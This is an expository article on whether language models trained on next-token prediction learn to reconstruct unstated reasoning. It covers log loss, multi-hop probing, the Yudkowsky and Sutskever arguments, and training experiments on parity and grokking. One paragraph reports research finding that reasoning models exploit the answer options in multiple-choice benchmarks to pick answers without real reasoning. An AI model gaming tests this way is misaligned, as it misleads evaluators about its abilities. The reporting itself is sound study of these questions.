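# Reconstructing unstated reasoning when predicting conclusions, proofs and expert moves

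## Text that gives results without the reasoning behind them

Unstated reasoning is the set of steps that produced a recorded result but do not appear in the record. An answer key gives a number without the working. A textbook proof starts from a construction that works and omits the attempts that led to it. The score of a chess game lists the moves but not the plans behind them. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting text, and much of that text leaves out the reasoning that produced it. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the "compressed final outcome of a verbose human thought process".

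Researchers disagree about whether a network that learns to predict such results also learns to work out the missing steps. A proof step or chess move often rests on planning or on search, which means trying out options and their consequences before choosing. Training by prediction alone could therefore build planning or search into a network if predicting the results well requires redoing that work. It may not if rules that need less computation predict the results nearly as well.

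### How a network learns to predict text

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers and symbols. In next-token prediction, the network receives the beginning of a document and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The penalty, called log loss, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for 0.01, and zero for 1. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model) in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

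Log loss depends only on $p$, the probability the network gives the correct token. Two networks that give that token the same probability have the same loss, even if one used algebra and the other a lucky association.

The network computes the probabilities in a forward pass, one run of the input through its layers. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors, partly by moving information between positions in the text and partly by using information stored in the parameters during training. The intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. The number of layers is fixed (32 in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, for example), and a step that uses the result of another step has to happen in a later layer, so one pass can fit only a limited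 number of dependent steps.

A model gets around that limit when it writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written out before the answer. Each token it writes brings a new forward pass, and later passes can read the earlier tokens. But when a training document omits the working, the model has to predict the result directly from the question. Any intermediate results it computes exist only as activations inside the network. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

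### Three results and what their records omit

Ruan and colleagues print a problem that asks for the larger of two consecutive perfect squares that differ by 35. If the squares are $n^2$ and $(n+1)^2$, their difference is $2n+1$, so $2n+1=35$ and $n=17$, which makes the squares 289 and 324. An answer key would give only 324, without the equation or the value of $n$.

Suppose for simplicity that 324 is a single token. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 would get a penalty of 6.9. One that used the words "perfect squares" to spread its probability evenly over only the 31 squares in that range would get 3.4. One that did the algebra and gave 324 a probability of 0.99 would get 0.01. So the words "perfect squares" account for about half of the possible reduction in the penalty, before any algebra.

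Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step, and Mathlib is its shared library. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite* reproduces the library's proof that there are infinitely many primes, in the form that for every $n$ there is a prime at least as large as $n$. The proof starts by taking $p$ to be the smallest prime factor of $n!+1$, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. For $n=4$, $n!+1$ is $24+1=25$, whose smallest prime factor is 5. The remaining lines check that this choice works. If $p$ were no larger than $n$, it would divide $n!$. Since it also divides $n!+1$, it would have to divide 1, which no prime does.

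A person might arrive at $n!+1$ by looking for a number that no prime up to $n$ divides, and noticing that one more than a common multiple of those primes has that property. The proof shows that $n!+1$ works but omits this reasoning. *Elementary Number Theory*, a textbook chapter from the Lean community, gives much the same argument in ordinary prose, and it also goes straight from the claim to a prime factor of $n!+1$. A network predicting either text has to put probability on the factorial with little more than the theorem to go on.

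At the 1974 Chess Olympiad in Nice, Anatoly Karpov played White against Wolfgang Unzicker. The a-file, the column at the left edge of the board, was the only one without pawns, and both players had a rook on it. On move 24 Karpov put a bishop on a7, deep in Black's half and directly in front of Black's rook. The bishop captured nothing and attacked nothing of importance. The game score records only "24.Ba7".

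The Brazilian grandmaster Leitão, in *Karpov x Unzicker*, explains that Black was getting ready to trade rooks and then bring his other rook to the file, and that the bishop prevents the trade. Kapnisis (2025), in *Boa Constrictor*, adds that with the file blocked, White could line up both his rooks behind the bishop undisturbed, which he did two moves later with 26.Rea1. Black was short of space for the rest of the game. Kapnisis says the bishop stayed on a7 for 22 moves and Unzicker resigned as soon as it left, but Leitão's score stops at move 44 with the bishop still in place, and ChessBase's *Modern Classics* also gives 44 moves. In either version, most of what made the move good came after it, so a network that reads the score in order reaches the move before most of the evidence for it.

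### Hops and bridge entities

Missing steps in algebra, proofs and chess are hard to study because they can be long and take many forms, so much of the research uses questions with exactly one missing step. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Completing this prompt requires knowing that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and that his mother is Lula. Retrieving or inferring each fact is called a hop. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the result of the first hop and the starting point of the second.

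The sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is Lula" states an answer but leaves out the reasoning step that the singer is Stevie Wonder. This step is much easier for an experimenter to look for than a chess plan, because it is a single, known fact.

### Recall, heuristic or derivation

A network might predict a token like 324 or Lula by recalling a stored answer. The squares problem may be on the web with its solution, and Euclid's theorem and its proof certainly are, in many textbooks. Leitão introduces 24.Ba7 by remarking that a player well versed in the classics has to recognise it instantly, which is also recall, though by a person. All three running examples are so well known, or so easily copied, that predicting any of them correctly would be weak evidence of anything beyond memory. They show what is missing from a record but would make poor tests.

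A network might instead apply an answer-level heuristic, a learned rule that goes from features of the question to the answer without computing the steps between. One example is guessing perfect squares because the question mentions them. For the proof, the rule might be that proofs of the existence of a prime larger than $n$ tend to open with a factorial; for the chess move, that the side with more space should usually avoid trades. Heuristics can be sound, and human experts rely on them. Some work only because of an accidental regularity in the training data, and these are called shortcuts. If the training text discussed the mothers of singers mostly in connection with Stevie Wonder, a network could learn to answer "Lula" to every question about the mother of a song's singer. It would be right about "Superstition" and wrong about Michael Jackson's "Thriller".

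Or the network might derive the result: find Stevie Wonder and then look up his mother, or solve for 17 and then square 18.

Yang and colleagues expect a language model to combine several pathways in a single prediction, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to real multi-hop inference. If so, a flat yes or no to whether the model reasons on a given kind of question will usually mislead, and it makes more sense to ask how much each pathway contributes.

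The network's derivation may also differ from the author's. The squares problem can also be solved by noticing that the difference between two consecutive squares equals the sum of their roots, and that the consecutive numbers that add up to 35 are 17 and 18. A network that used this method would print the same 324. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) report that when language models answer multi-hop questions, their middle layers represent a set of potential intermediate answers. A person answering the question about "Superstition" would more likely think of one singer.

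In proofs and chess, a valid step is more likely to differ from the recorded one, because the network has to predict the author's choice. The Lean textbook chapter proves that there are infinitely many primes using $n!+1$, and also by multiplying together a finite set of primes and adding 1. ZIB (2024), a mathematics institute in Berlin, instead uses the Fermat numbers $F_n = 2^{2^n}+1$ and shows that the product of all those before $F_n$ equals $F_n-2$. Any factor shared by two Fermat numbers must then divide 2, and they are all odd, so each has at least one prime factor that no other has. A network that worked out the Fermat proof from scratch and put all its probability on it would incur a high loss on a text that uses $n!+1$. To predict well, it would have to account for both which proofs work and which ones authors tend to write down.

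The Karpov game has an even plainer case at move 23, just before the famous move, when he retreated a bishop to b1. Kapnisis marks the retreat as dubious and thinks another square more natural. The token to predict is still the move Karpov played, so finding the better retreat would not help.

### How to tell them apart

A model can predict the right token on a familiar question by recall, heuristics or derivation, so accuracy on such questions doesn't show which one it used. Researchers rely on other kinds of observation, each of which rules out a different explanation.

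The simplest test is whether a network succeeds on combinations it never saw in training. Suppose the training text states who sings "Superstition" and, somewhere else, who Stevie Wonder's mother is, but never connects the two. A network that still completes the two-hop prompt cannot be recalling a stored answer. Experimenters can also change the 35 in the squares problem to 4,001, for which the answer is 4,004,001 and a stored copy is unlikely. Heuristics are harder to exclude because they can also work on new cases, so experimenters must check that no feature of the question gives the answer away. The test also requires knowing what is in the training data. Experimenters know this when they write the data themselves, but if a model was trained on a large part of the web, nobody can be sure that a given combination never occurred.

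Researchers can also look for intermediate results in the activations. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. Yang and colleagues use a more direct method. They take the network's vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", convert it into token probabilities as though it were the last layer's output, and check how probable "Stevie" is. Then they replace the song with "Thriller" and see whether the probability drops. For the squares problem, one would look for 17 or 18, and for Karpov's bishop move, some trace of two rooks behind the bishop. But finding an intermediate result does not show that the answer depends on it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises several studies in which a language model retrieves the correct bridge entity but its higher layers often do not use it.

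That is why experimenters change the intermediate result and watch the answer. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. In the squares problem, the experimenter could replace the activations that seem to carry $n$ with those from a version where the difference is 37. If the network computes the answer from $n$, its output should move from 324 to 361, although the question still says 35. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made a closely related intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. As *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* recounts the experiment, they gave the model a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, and got Sacramento instead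 of Austin, a change that a stored link from Dallas to Austin would not produce.

Results are seldom so clean across many questions. Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models by raising the internal signal for the bridge entity and checking whether the output moved closer to what the model says when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. Both hops behaved as latent reasoning predicts in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. For some types of question the figure was above 80%. They suspect their numbers are a lower bound, because they looked for the reasoning at one position and in one layer at a time, and a network may well spread it over many. An experimenter who finds no intermediate result may therefore only have looked in the wrong place.

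## The argument that predicting a result requires reconstructing its derivation

Write $c$ for the context (a question, a theorem, the moves of a game so far), $x$ for the recorded result, and $z$ for the unstated reasoning that led from one to the other. Probability theory connects them:

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\, P(x \mid z, c)$$

The probability of a result is a sum over every line of reasoning $z$ the author might have followed, where each term is the probability of $z$ multiplied by the chance that $z$ leads to that result. Statisticians call $z$ a latent variable because it affects the data without appearing in it.

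As an example with invented figures, suppose 90% of authors proving that there are infinitely many primes look for a number that no small prime divides, and the other 10% use Fermat numbers. Of the first group, 60% use $n!+1$ and the rest multiply some primes together and add 1. The probability that a factorial comes next is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.54$.

It is tempting to read the equation as a recipe, and to conclude that a good predictor must run through the author's possible thoughts. But the equation only states that two numbers are equal. If $Q(x \mid c)$ is the probability the network gives to $x$, its average log loss is

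$$-\sum_x P(x \mid c)\log Q(x \mid c) = H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q)$$

Here $H(P)$, the entropy, is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. $D(P \,\|\, Q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise. So the best possible network gives the factorial a probability of 0.54. It can arrive at this number by weighing the strategies of different authors, or by storing it.

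Sometimes the sum simplifies so much that a predictor doesn't need to reconstruct any of the reasoning. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 20 times in private and announces only whether the number of heads was even. The equation has a term for each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of flips, and the terms add up to one half. A predictor that always answers one half is optimal, even though it considers none of the sequences.

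### What a derivation is worth in bits

Dividing the log loss by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts it to bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit. A network that gives the right final answer 20% probability without deriving it has a loss of $-\log_2 0.20 = 2.32$ bits. One that derives the answer and gives it 95% has a loss of 0.07 bits. Deriving the answer therefore reduces the loss on that token by 2.25 bits, about as much as narrowing five equally likely options down to one.

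But training averages the loss over every token, and most tokens are not final answers. If one token in 10,000 is an answer of this kind, deriving these answers lowers the average loss by about 0.0002 bits per token. The derivation reduces the loss on an answer by the full 2.25 bits only if the network could otherwise do no better than the 20% guess. If a shortcut already raised the probability to 60%, deriving the answer would reduce the loss by only another 0.66 bits.

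### Yudkowsky's predictor and Sutskever's detective

The best-known argument for reconstruction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he responds to the idea that a network trained on human text can be no smarter than the people who wrote it. He points out that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its two factors. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a network that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what follows.

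Yudkowsky then extends the point to ordinary writing. A predictor has to work out which error a person will make, which the person making it doesn't have to do. He also imagines someone who is asked to make up random words and ends with "mongo", and a mind that has read that person's entire social media history and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Such a mind would have to model "the thoughts in your mind whose shadow is your text output". He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a network solved it by thinking as humans do.

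Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a more everyday example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, recorded the day after GPT-4 came out, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asks Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and says he will now name the culprit, and the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that a network must understand more of the book to get better at predicting that word, and Huang replied that this takes a fair amount of reasoning. Sutskever made the general claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it.

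These are good arguments that a perfect predictor would be very capable. They show that an actual network reconstructs unstated reasoning only if four premises hold: the result depends on the reasoning, no function that takes less computation predicts the result nearly as well, a single forward pass can carry out the reasoning, and training finds a way to do so.

### Does the result depend on the reasoning?

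Yudkowsky's examples are hard to predict for different reasons. In the list of products, each product completely determines its two prime factors, so the predictor lacks only the computation needed to find them. The same is true of the squares problem, where the difference of 35 determines 17, 18 and 324. When someone makes up "mongo", the predictor lacks information, because whatever made that word come to mind is in the speaker's head, and perhaps partly in old posts.

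The equation covers both cases, but the limits on the predictor differ. With enough computation, the loss on a prime factor could fall to nearly zero. The imagined mind that gives "mongo" 20% still has a loss of 2.3 bits, and if the speaker's history holds no further clue, thinking longer will not reduce it. The best a predictor can do then is spread its probability over the thoughts the speaker might have had.

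In a reply first posted on the Alignment Forum and copied under Yudkowsky's post, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit makes a related distinction between systematic and random human errors. He says the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to imitate the process that led to it. For example, the easiest way to predict the answers of a pupil who always forgets to carry when adding is to add without carrying. Kulveit compares predicting someone's random errors to predicting lottery numbers, and thinks a mind with limited resources would spend little effort on it.

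Expert moves and proof steps fall somewhere in between. The position on the board does much to determine which moves made sense for Karpov, but his choice among them also depended on preferences that aren't recorded in the game score.

### Cheaper functions

A network could get better at predicting the culprit in a detective novel without following the clues, by learning the conventions of the genre. The culprit is rarely the first person the police arrest and is often someone the reader has had little reason to suspect. With eight suspects, a blind guess has a log loss of 3 bits. If knowledge of the genre raised the probability of the right name to 40%, the loss would fall to 1.3 bits. Sutskever's example shows that following the plot would help, but not how much of a real network's improvement comes from doing so.

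Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness, because the options can give the answer away. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tests 27 language models on 15 question-answering benchmarks, with and without showing them the options before they reason. Models can use the options to work backward, rule out unlikely choices or pick up on patterns in how the choices look. Current reasoning models were especially good at this, so the shortcuts help even models that have room to write out a derivation.

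The best case for the premise is arithmetic. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that brains also learn by prediction, and that children learn to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". The post admits that this is an oversimplification, and a table of the 100 single-digit sums would predict the teacher just as well. But there are about $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for any network to store, so a network that reliably gets their sums right must be doing something equivalent to adding.

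Even in addition, a rule that skips most of the carrying achieves a low log loss. Suppose each digit of the answer is one token. A digit in the middle depends on the two digits above it and on whether a 1 carries over from the column to the right. There is a carry if that column adds up to 10 or more, and none if it adds up to 8 or less. The answer depends on columns further to the right only when the column adds up to exactly 9, which happens 10% of the time with random digits. A rule that looks at two columns, and guesses between the two possible digits when the carry is uncertain, is therefore right about 95% of the time on each middle digit. Its loss is about 0.1 bits per digit, against 3.3 for a blind guess, so the full carrying procedure would reduce the loss by only another 0.1 bits.

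If the same rule assumed "no carry" whenever it was unsure, it would get about a third of complete ten-digit sums wrong. So a network can have close to the best possible loss and still often fail at the task a person would test it on. This counts against the argument from prediction, because many gaps in a network's reasoning don't raise its loss much.

The rule that needs less computation still leaves some loss, which a network with enough capacity and training data could reduce by learning to carry. How close such a rule can get to the optimum depends on the problem. In the coin example, one is exactly optimal, but no known one comes close for factoring large numbers.

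### How much fits in one forward pass

Yudkowsky argues, in part, that GPT-4 has to predict, in 200 serial steps "or however many layers it's got", text that someone may have crafted over hours or days. A maths answer sheet is a purer example of the same problem, and can be read as an incentive for the network to do quickly and silently what a student does slowly on paper. Whether the network can do this depends on how many steps fit in one pass.

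The algebra in the squares problem takes about four dependent steps, so a model with 32 layers has enough layers to do it if each step takes only a few.

Theorists have studied a limit on how transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models, handle longer problems. One example is working out where a ball ends up when it starts under one of five cups in a row and the cups are rearranged by a list of swaps, such as "second and fifth". If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds and numerical precision is limited, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, however well trained, can answer this immediately for lists of every length.

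William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much writing intermediate tokens changes this depends on how many the model may write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly generalised transformer can solve every problem of the cup kind, meaning any that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could solve by reading the input once. For the cups, the model could write down the ball's position after each swap. If the number may grow as any polynomial in the length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

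These results concern what happens as inputs grow without bound, and are easy to overinterpret. Swaps can be combined before anyone knows where the ball is, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Ten such rounds cover 1,024 swaps. If each round takes one or two layers, 32 layers are enough for any list of swaps likely to appear in a book.

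Other problems seem to have no such trick. One example is squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by some large number $N$, and repeating. Each step needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows how to skip ahead without the prime factors of $N$. If a text states the result after 1,000 repetitions, a model with 32 layers has too few layers to derive it in one pass by any known method, so it can only recall the answer or guess.

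So the depth limit rules out reconstructing long derivations in which every step needs the previous one. It doesn't rule out reconstructing short derivations, or long ones that can be done in parallel. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times in one pass, would raise the limit.

Sutskever made a similar concession in 2023. When Huang asked him about reasoning, he suggested that asking the network to think out loud might address some kind of limitation, and added that it "remains to be seen just how far the basic neural network will go". He told Patel that models were quite good at multistep reasoning when they could think out loud, but bad at doing it mentally. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of his detective example, in which the network has to name the culprit immediately after the detective's announcement.

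### Whether training finds the derivation

Training may not find the function with the lowest loss, even if the network can represent it. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, illustrated this in the comments on Yudkowsky's post with a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A network that won a third of its games after training would have learned nothing, since random play does as well. He thinks we can learn little from a task's difficulty when the network is nowhere near perfect performance.

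Kulveit disputes the same step with a different argument. Human brains also work partly by minimising prediction error, in their case on sensory input. Predicting that input perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, because either would take an understanding of nearly everything. Yet people can't predict lottery numbers, however much they might gain from it. On his view, what a network learns depends on its data and on how it uses limited resources, and we can infer very little about either from how hard perfect prediction would be.

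This is a good objection to inferring that a network will be able to do a task because the task is hard. It doesn't show that prediction can't produce reasoning, and the comparison with brains suggests that it can. Astral Codex Ten uses the comparison that way, and describes research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The breaks are set by a maximum line width, which need not appear anywhere in the text. Claude keeps track of how many characters the current line has, in a representation shaped like a helix in six dimensions, and compares that count with the width by an operation that amounts to rotating the helix. No one taught it to count characters. This is a clear example of a network computing an unstated quantity because it helps prediction, although counting is much simpler than planning a proof.

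Line breaks are also common, so a network gets a lot of practice predicting them. Ward A, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, points out that the log loss counts every token equally. In a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya, people care whether the model predicts "Kenya", but predicting "capital" after "the" matters just as much to the loss. Training adjusts parameters in the direction that immediately lowers the loss. A partly learned association already helps, while half of a derivation may not help at all. This favours heuristics early on, and once the network has learned them, there is less loss left for a derivation to remove.

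Christiano also raises the possibility that a model does its most useful thinking by predicting what a human would say, rather than in order to predict it. He suggests comparing a model that predicts the outcome of a news story directly with one that predicts a human thinking step by step about the outcome. If the step-by-step version does better, some of the model's ability comes from copying thoughts that people wrote down. He expects each version to be better in some ways, since the model has picked up a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. The copying would hardly matter if prediction were perfect, but he expects AI to transform the world well before then, so he regards how much it contributes as an empirical question.

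If he is right, good reasoning in a chain of thought is weak evidence that a model has reconstructed unstated reasoning, because the model may have learned those steps from texts that state them.

*Why Think Step by Step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) argues that written steps can help even when the network already has all the relevant knowledge, because texts tend to mention things together when they directly influence each other. Suppose half of all towns are in the mountains. Snow falls in 90% of mountain towns and 10% of the others, and shops sell skis in 90% of snowy towns and 10% of the others. Books on geography mention mountains and snow, and books on shopping mention snow and skis, but no book says whether shops in mountain towns sell skis.

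A network trained on these books can learn both relations accurately. But it has never seen mountains and skis together, so if asked directly whether a mountain town has skis, its natural guess is the overall share of towns with skis, 50%. If it first considers whether the town has snow, it gets $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, which is the latent-variable equation with snow as $z$. The average loss falls from 1 bit to 0.68 bits.

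Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple chain of variables. Estimating the relation between distant variables directly gives a biased answer, and going through the variables in between reduces the bias. They then trained language models on artificial data from larger networks of linked variables, showing only some of the variables in each training sample. Intermediate steps improved the models' estimates only when the variables that appeared together strongly influenced each other.

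The theorem describes an idealised learner, and a real network might learn to combine the two relations without writing out the intermediate step. But the training text never puts mountains next to skis, so the loss never scores that prediction and a wrong guess goes uncorrected. Adding guessed thoughts to the training text is one way to supply the missing connection. Otherwise the network has to learn to combine facts from other cases, where a text does state the distant relation, and then do the same for mountains and skis.

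## Training experiments: what models learn from answers alone

Researchers who write the training text themselves can rule out memorized answers and, with some care, shortcuts. Most such experiments use small networks and artificial data, so it is unclear how well their findings apply to models trained on web text.

### Bare answers mixed with worked solutions

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained networks to output the product of a string of 50 random bits, each written as 1 or −1. This product, called the string's parity, is −1 if the number of −1s is odd and 1 otherwise. In three quarters of the training sequences, the answer came straight after the bits. The rest were worked solutions that gave the running product after each bit, reaching the answer at the 50th step. The networks had the architecture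 of the language model GPT-2 and started from random parameters.

After training on next-token prediction with about 10 million sequences, the networks still scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Parity is especially hard to learn from answers, because a rule that ignores even one of the 50 bits predicts the product no better than guessing and so does not lower the loss. A network learning to add can start from the rule that looks at only two columns and improve on it, but a network learning parity has almost no partial progress to build on.

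The networks were large enough to compute parity, which even a small, shallow transformer can represent. Networks trained on next-token prediction eventually learned it on strings of 11 or 12 bits. But there are about $10^{15}$ strings of 50 bits, and researchers believe that the number of examples a network needs grows exponentially with the length of the string.

The worked solutions were much easier to learn because each running product depends only on the previous one and the next bit. When Tsilivis and colleagues sampled outputs from the networks' probabilities, about a quarter were correct worked solutions. The rest were guesses without working, half of them right, for an overall accuracy of $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 62.5\%$.

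The main test used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and the worked solutions disappeared from the output. A worked solution starts by repeating the first bit. A bare answer is just the parity, which the network can only guess and which equals the first bit half the time. With a 25% share of worked solutions, the probability that a worked solution is under way after the first bit is therefore $0.25/(0.25+0.375) = 0.4$. Stopping is more probable, so the network gives the first bit as its answer. For a share $p$ of worked solutions, this probability is $2p/(1+p)$, which exceeds one half when $p$ is above one third. In the experiments, networks started solving the problem at about that share.

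Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the network generates responses, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Accuracy under greedy decoding rose to 100% almost immediately, and the responses grew from one token to 50. The simplest version of the method trains only on correct responses. Worked solutions are always correct and guesses are correct half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a worked solution. One round raises the share of worked solutions from 25% to 40%, which is past the threshold. Starting from 1%, passing the threshold would take six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the method works as long as worked solutions are not exponentially rare.

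This explains why a few long demonstrations in the training text matter so much. Reinforcement learning can make a behaviour more common only if the network already produces it sometimes, and millions of bare answers had not taught the networks to find parity. Reinforcement learning didn't teach them to compute it silently either, and they kept writing out every step, as in the worked solutions.

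Multiplication gave similar results, although it needs longer chains of dependent steps than parity. When all 808,000 training examples included the working, networks learned multiplication quickly. When only 10% or 25% included it, accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near zero until reinforcement learning raised it, in some cases to about 100%. Reinforcement learning did not raise accuracy in the hardest setting, seven-digit numbers with 10% worked solutions, because none of the three networks had learned to produce worked solutions that it could amplify.

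Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model already trained on web text, did better. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on school maths problems, 5% of which had worked solutions. Its accuracy rose but levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned only on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then quickly closed the gap.

Training on worked steps does not guarantee that a network learns a general procedure. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication and other multi-step problems, one version on answers alone and another on worked steps. Both versions did well on problems of the sizes they had trained on and badly on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers tend to replace step-by-step reasoning with a kind of pattern matching.

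### Combining two facts after very long training

Two-hop questions about facts are easier to learn than parity because a network can learn each hop separately. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on many two-hop statements that omit the bridge entity, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They then tested whether it could complete two-hop statements it had not seen.

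After 14,000 training steps, the network had memorised its training examples, completing over 99% of them correctly, but its accuracy on unseen two-hop statements had never exceeded 9.2%. When Wang and colleagues trained it for about 50 times as long, its accuracy on the unseen statements approached 100%. Researchers call this kind of late generalisation grokking.

They explain the switch from memorising to looking up facts by how much the network has to store. This run had about 274,000 two-hop statements, which is 7.2 for each single fact used to make them, and about 40,000 single facts, so memorising everything takes about 314,000 entries. A network that looks up one fact and then the other needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 entries, because the two look-ups happen in different layers. Memorising comes first because it lowers the loss immediately, but training also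 included weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero and so favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay and a higher ratio of two-hop statements to facts both made the switch happen sooner. At a ratio of 18 to 1, the network reached 96.7% on unseen statements before it had finished fitting its training data. A larger dataset with the same ratio made no difference to the timing.

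These results strengthen the case for reconstruction in one respect, because they show that a preference for compact solutions can change a network that has already memorised its training data, while log loss alone gives no pressure to change. The effect has a firm limit, though. Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the single facts out of all two-hop training statements. The network learned these facts individually but still could not combine them after 2 million steps, because nothing in training pushed it to store a second copy in the later layers, where the second look-up takes place. When they made the first four layers share parameters with the last four, as in a looped transformer, the network did begin to combine such facts, though much more slowly. Jiaran Ye and colleagues, in *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), also found that networks trained on abstract symbols could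 handle the second hop only after seeing suitable two-hop queries.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to recovering something the training text never states. They gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, but left the values of 100 entities out of the training data. The data only compared these 100 with entities whose values it gave, in statements such as "X is younger than Y". When the trained network had to compare two of the 100 with each other, it was right 99.3% of the time. When prompted for the missing values, it gave most of them correctly. There were about 54 comparisons for each missing value (108,000 comparisons for 2,000 values), and each attribute had only 20 possible values. Storing one age takes less room than storing 54 comparisons, and it also lets the network make comparisons it has never seen.

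### The cost of each extra hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues measured how much training data longer chains of reasoning need. They made up 500 people in five tiers of 100, and linked each person to people in the next tier by 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training text contained a profile of every person, with sentences like "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each followed directly by its answer. They trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, from scratch.

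Every question starts from one of the 100 people in the bottom tier. Each hop can use any of the 20 relations, so there are $100 \times 20^k$ possible $k$-hop questions. Yao and colleagues trained networks on sets of several sizes and tested each network on questions it had not seen, where a guess would be right about 1% of the time.

| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest training set that worked | Accuracy | Accuracy with the next smaller set tried |
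|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | none tried |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% (100,000 questions) |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% (1,000,000 questions) |

Each extra hop therefore needed about ten times as many questions, although the sizes tested were so widely spaced that the true factor could be somewhat different. The share of possible questions that the network had to see fell from a half to an eighth, so it learned something that carried over to new questions. But the 500 profiles, which contain 10,000 facts, include everything needed to answer any of the questions. A person with those facts who knew what "the teacher of the instructor" means could answer four-hop questions without having seen one.

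The amount of training data needed seems to depend more on the number of possible combinations than on the number of look-ups. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for the first hop and one for the second, there were $100 \times 20 \times 20 = 40,000$ possible four-hop questions, the same as for two hops, and the network learned them from 20,000 examples. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 gave the same thresholds on this dataset. On a smaller dataset, larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, still needed steeply more data for each additional hop.

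Networks needed much less data when they learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones. In that order, 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones were enough, together about a ninth of the original 2 million. Mixing the same shorter questions in from the start helped much less, and the networks still needed the full 2 million four-hop questions. This is a problem for learning reconstruction from web text, which is not sorted so that short inferences come before the longer ones that build on them.

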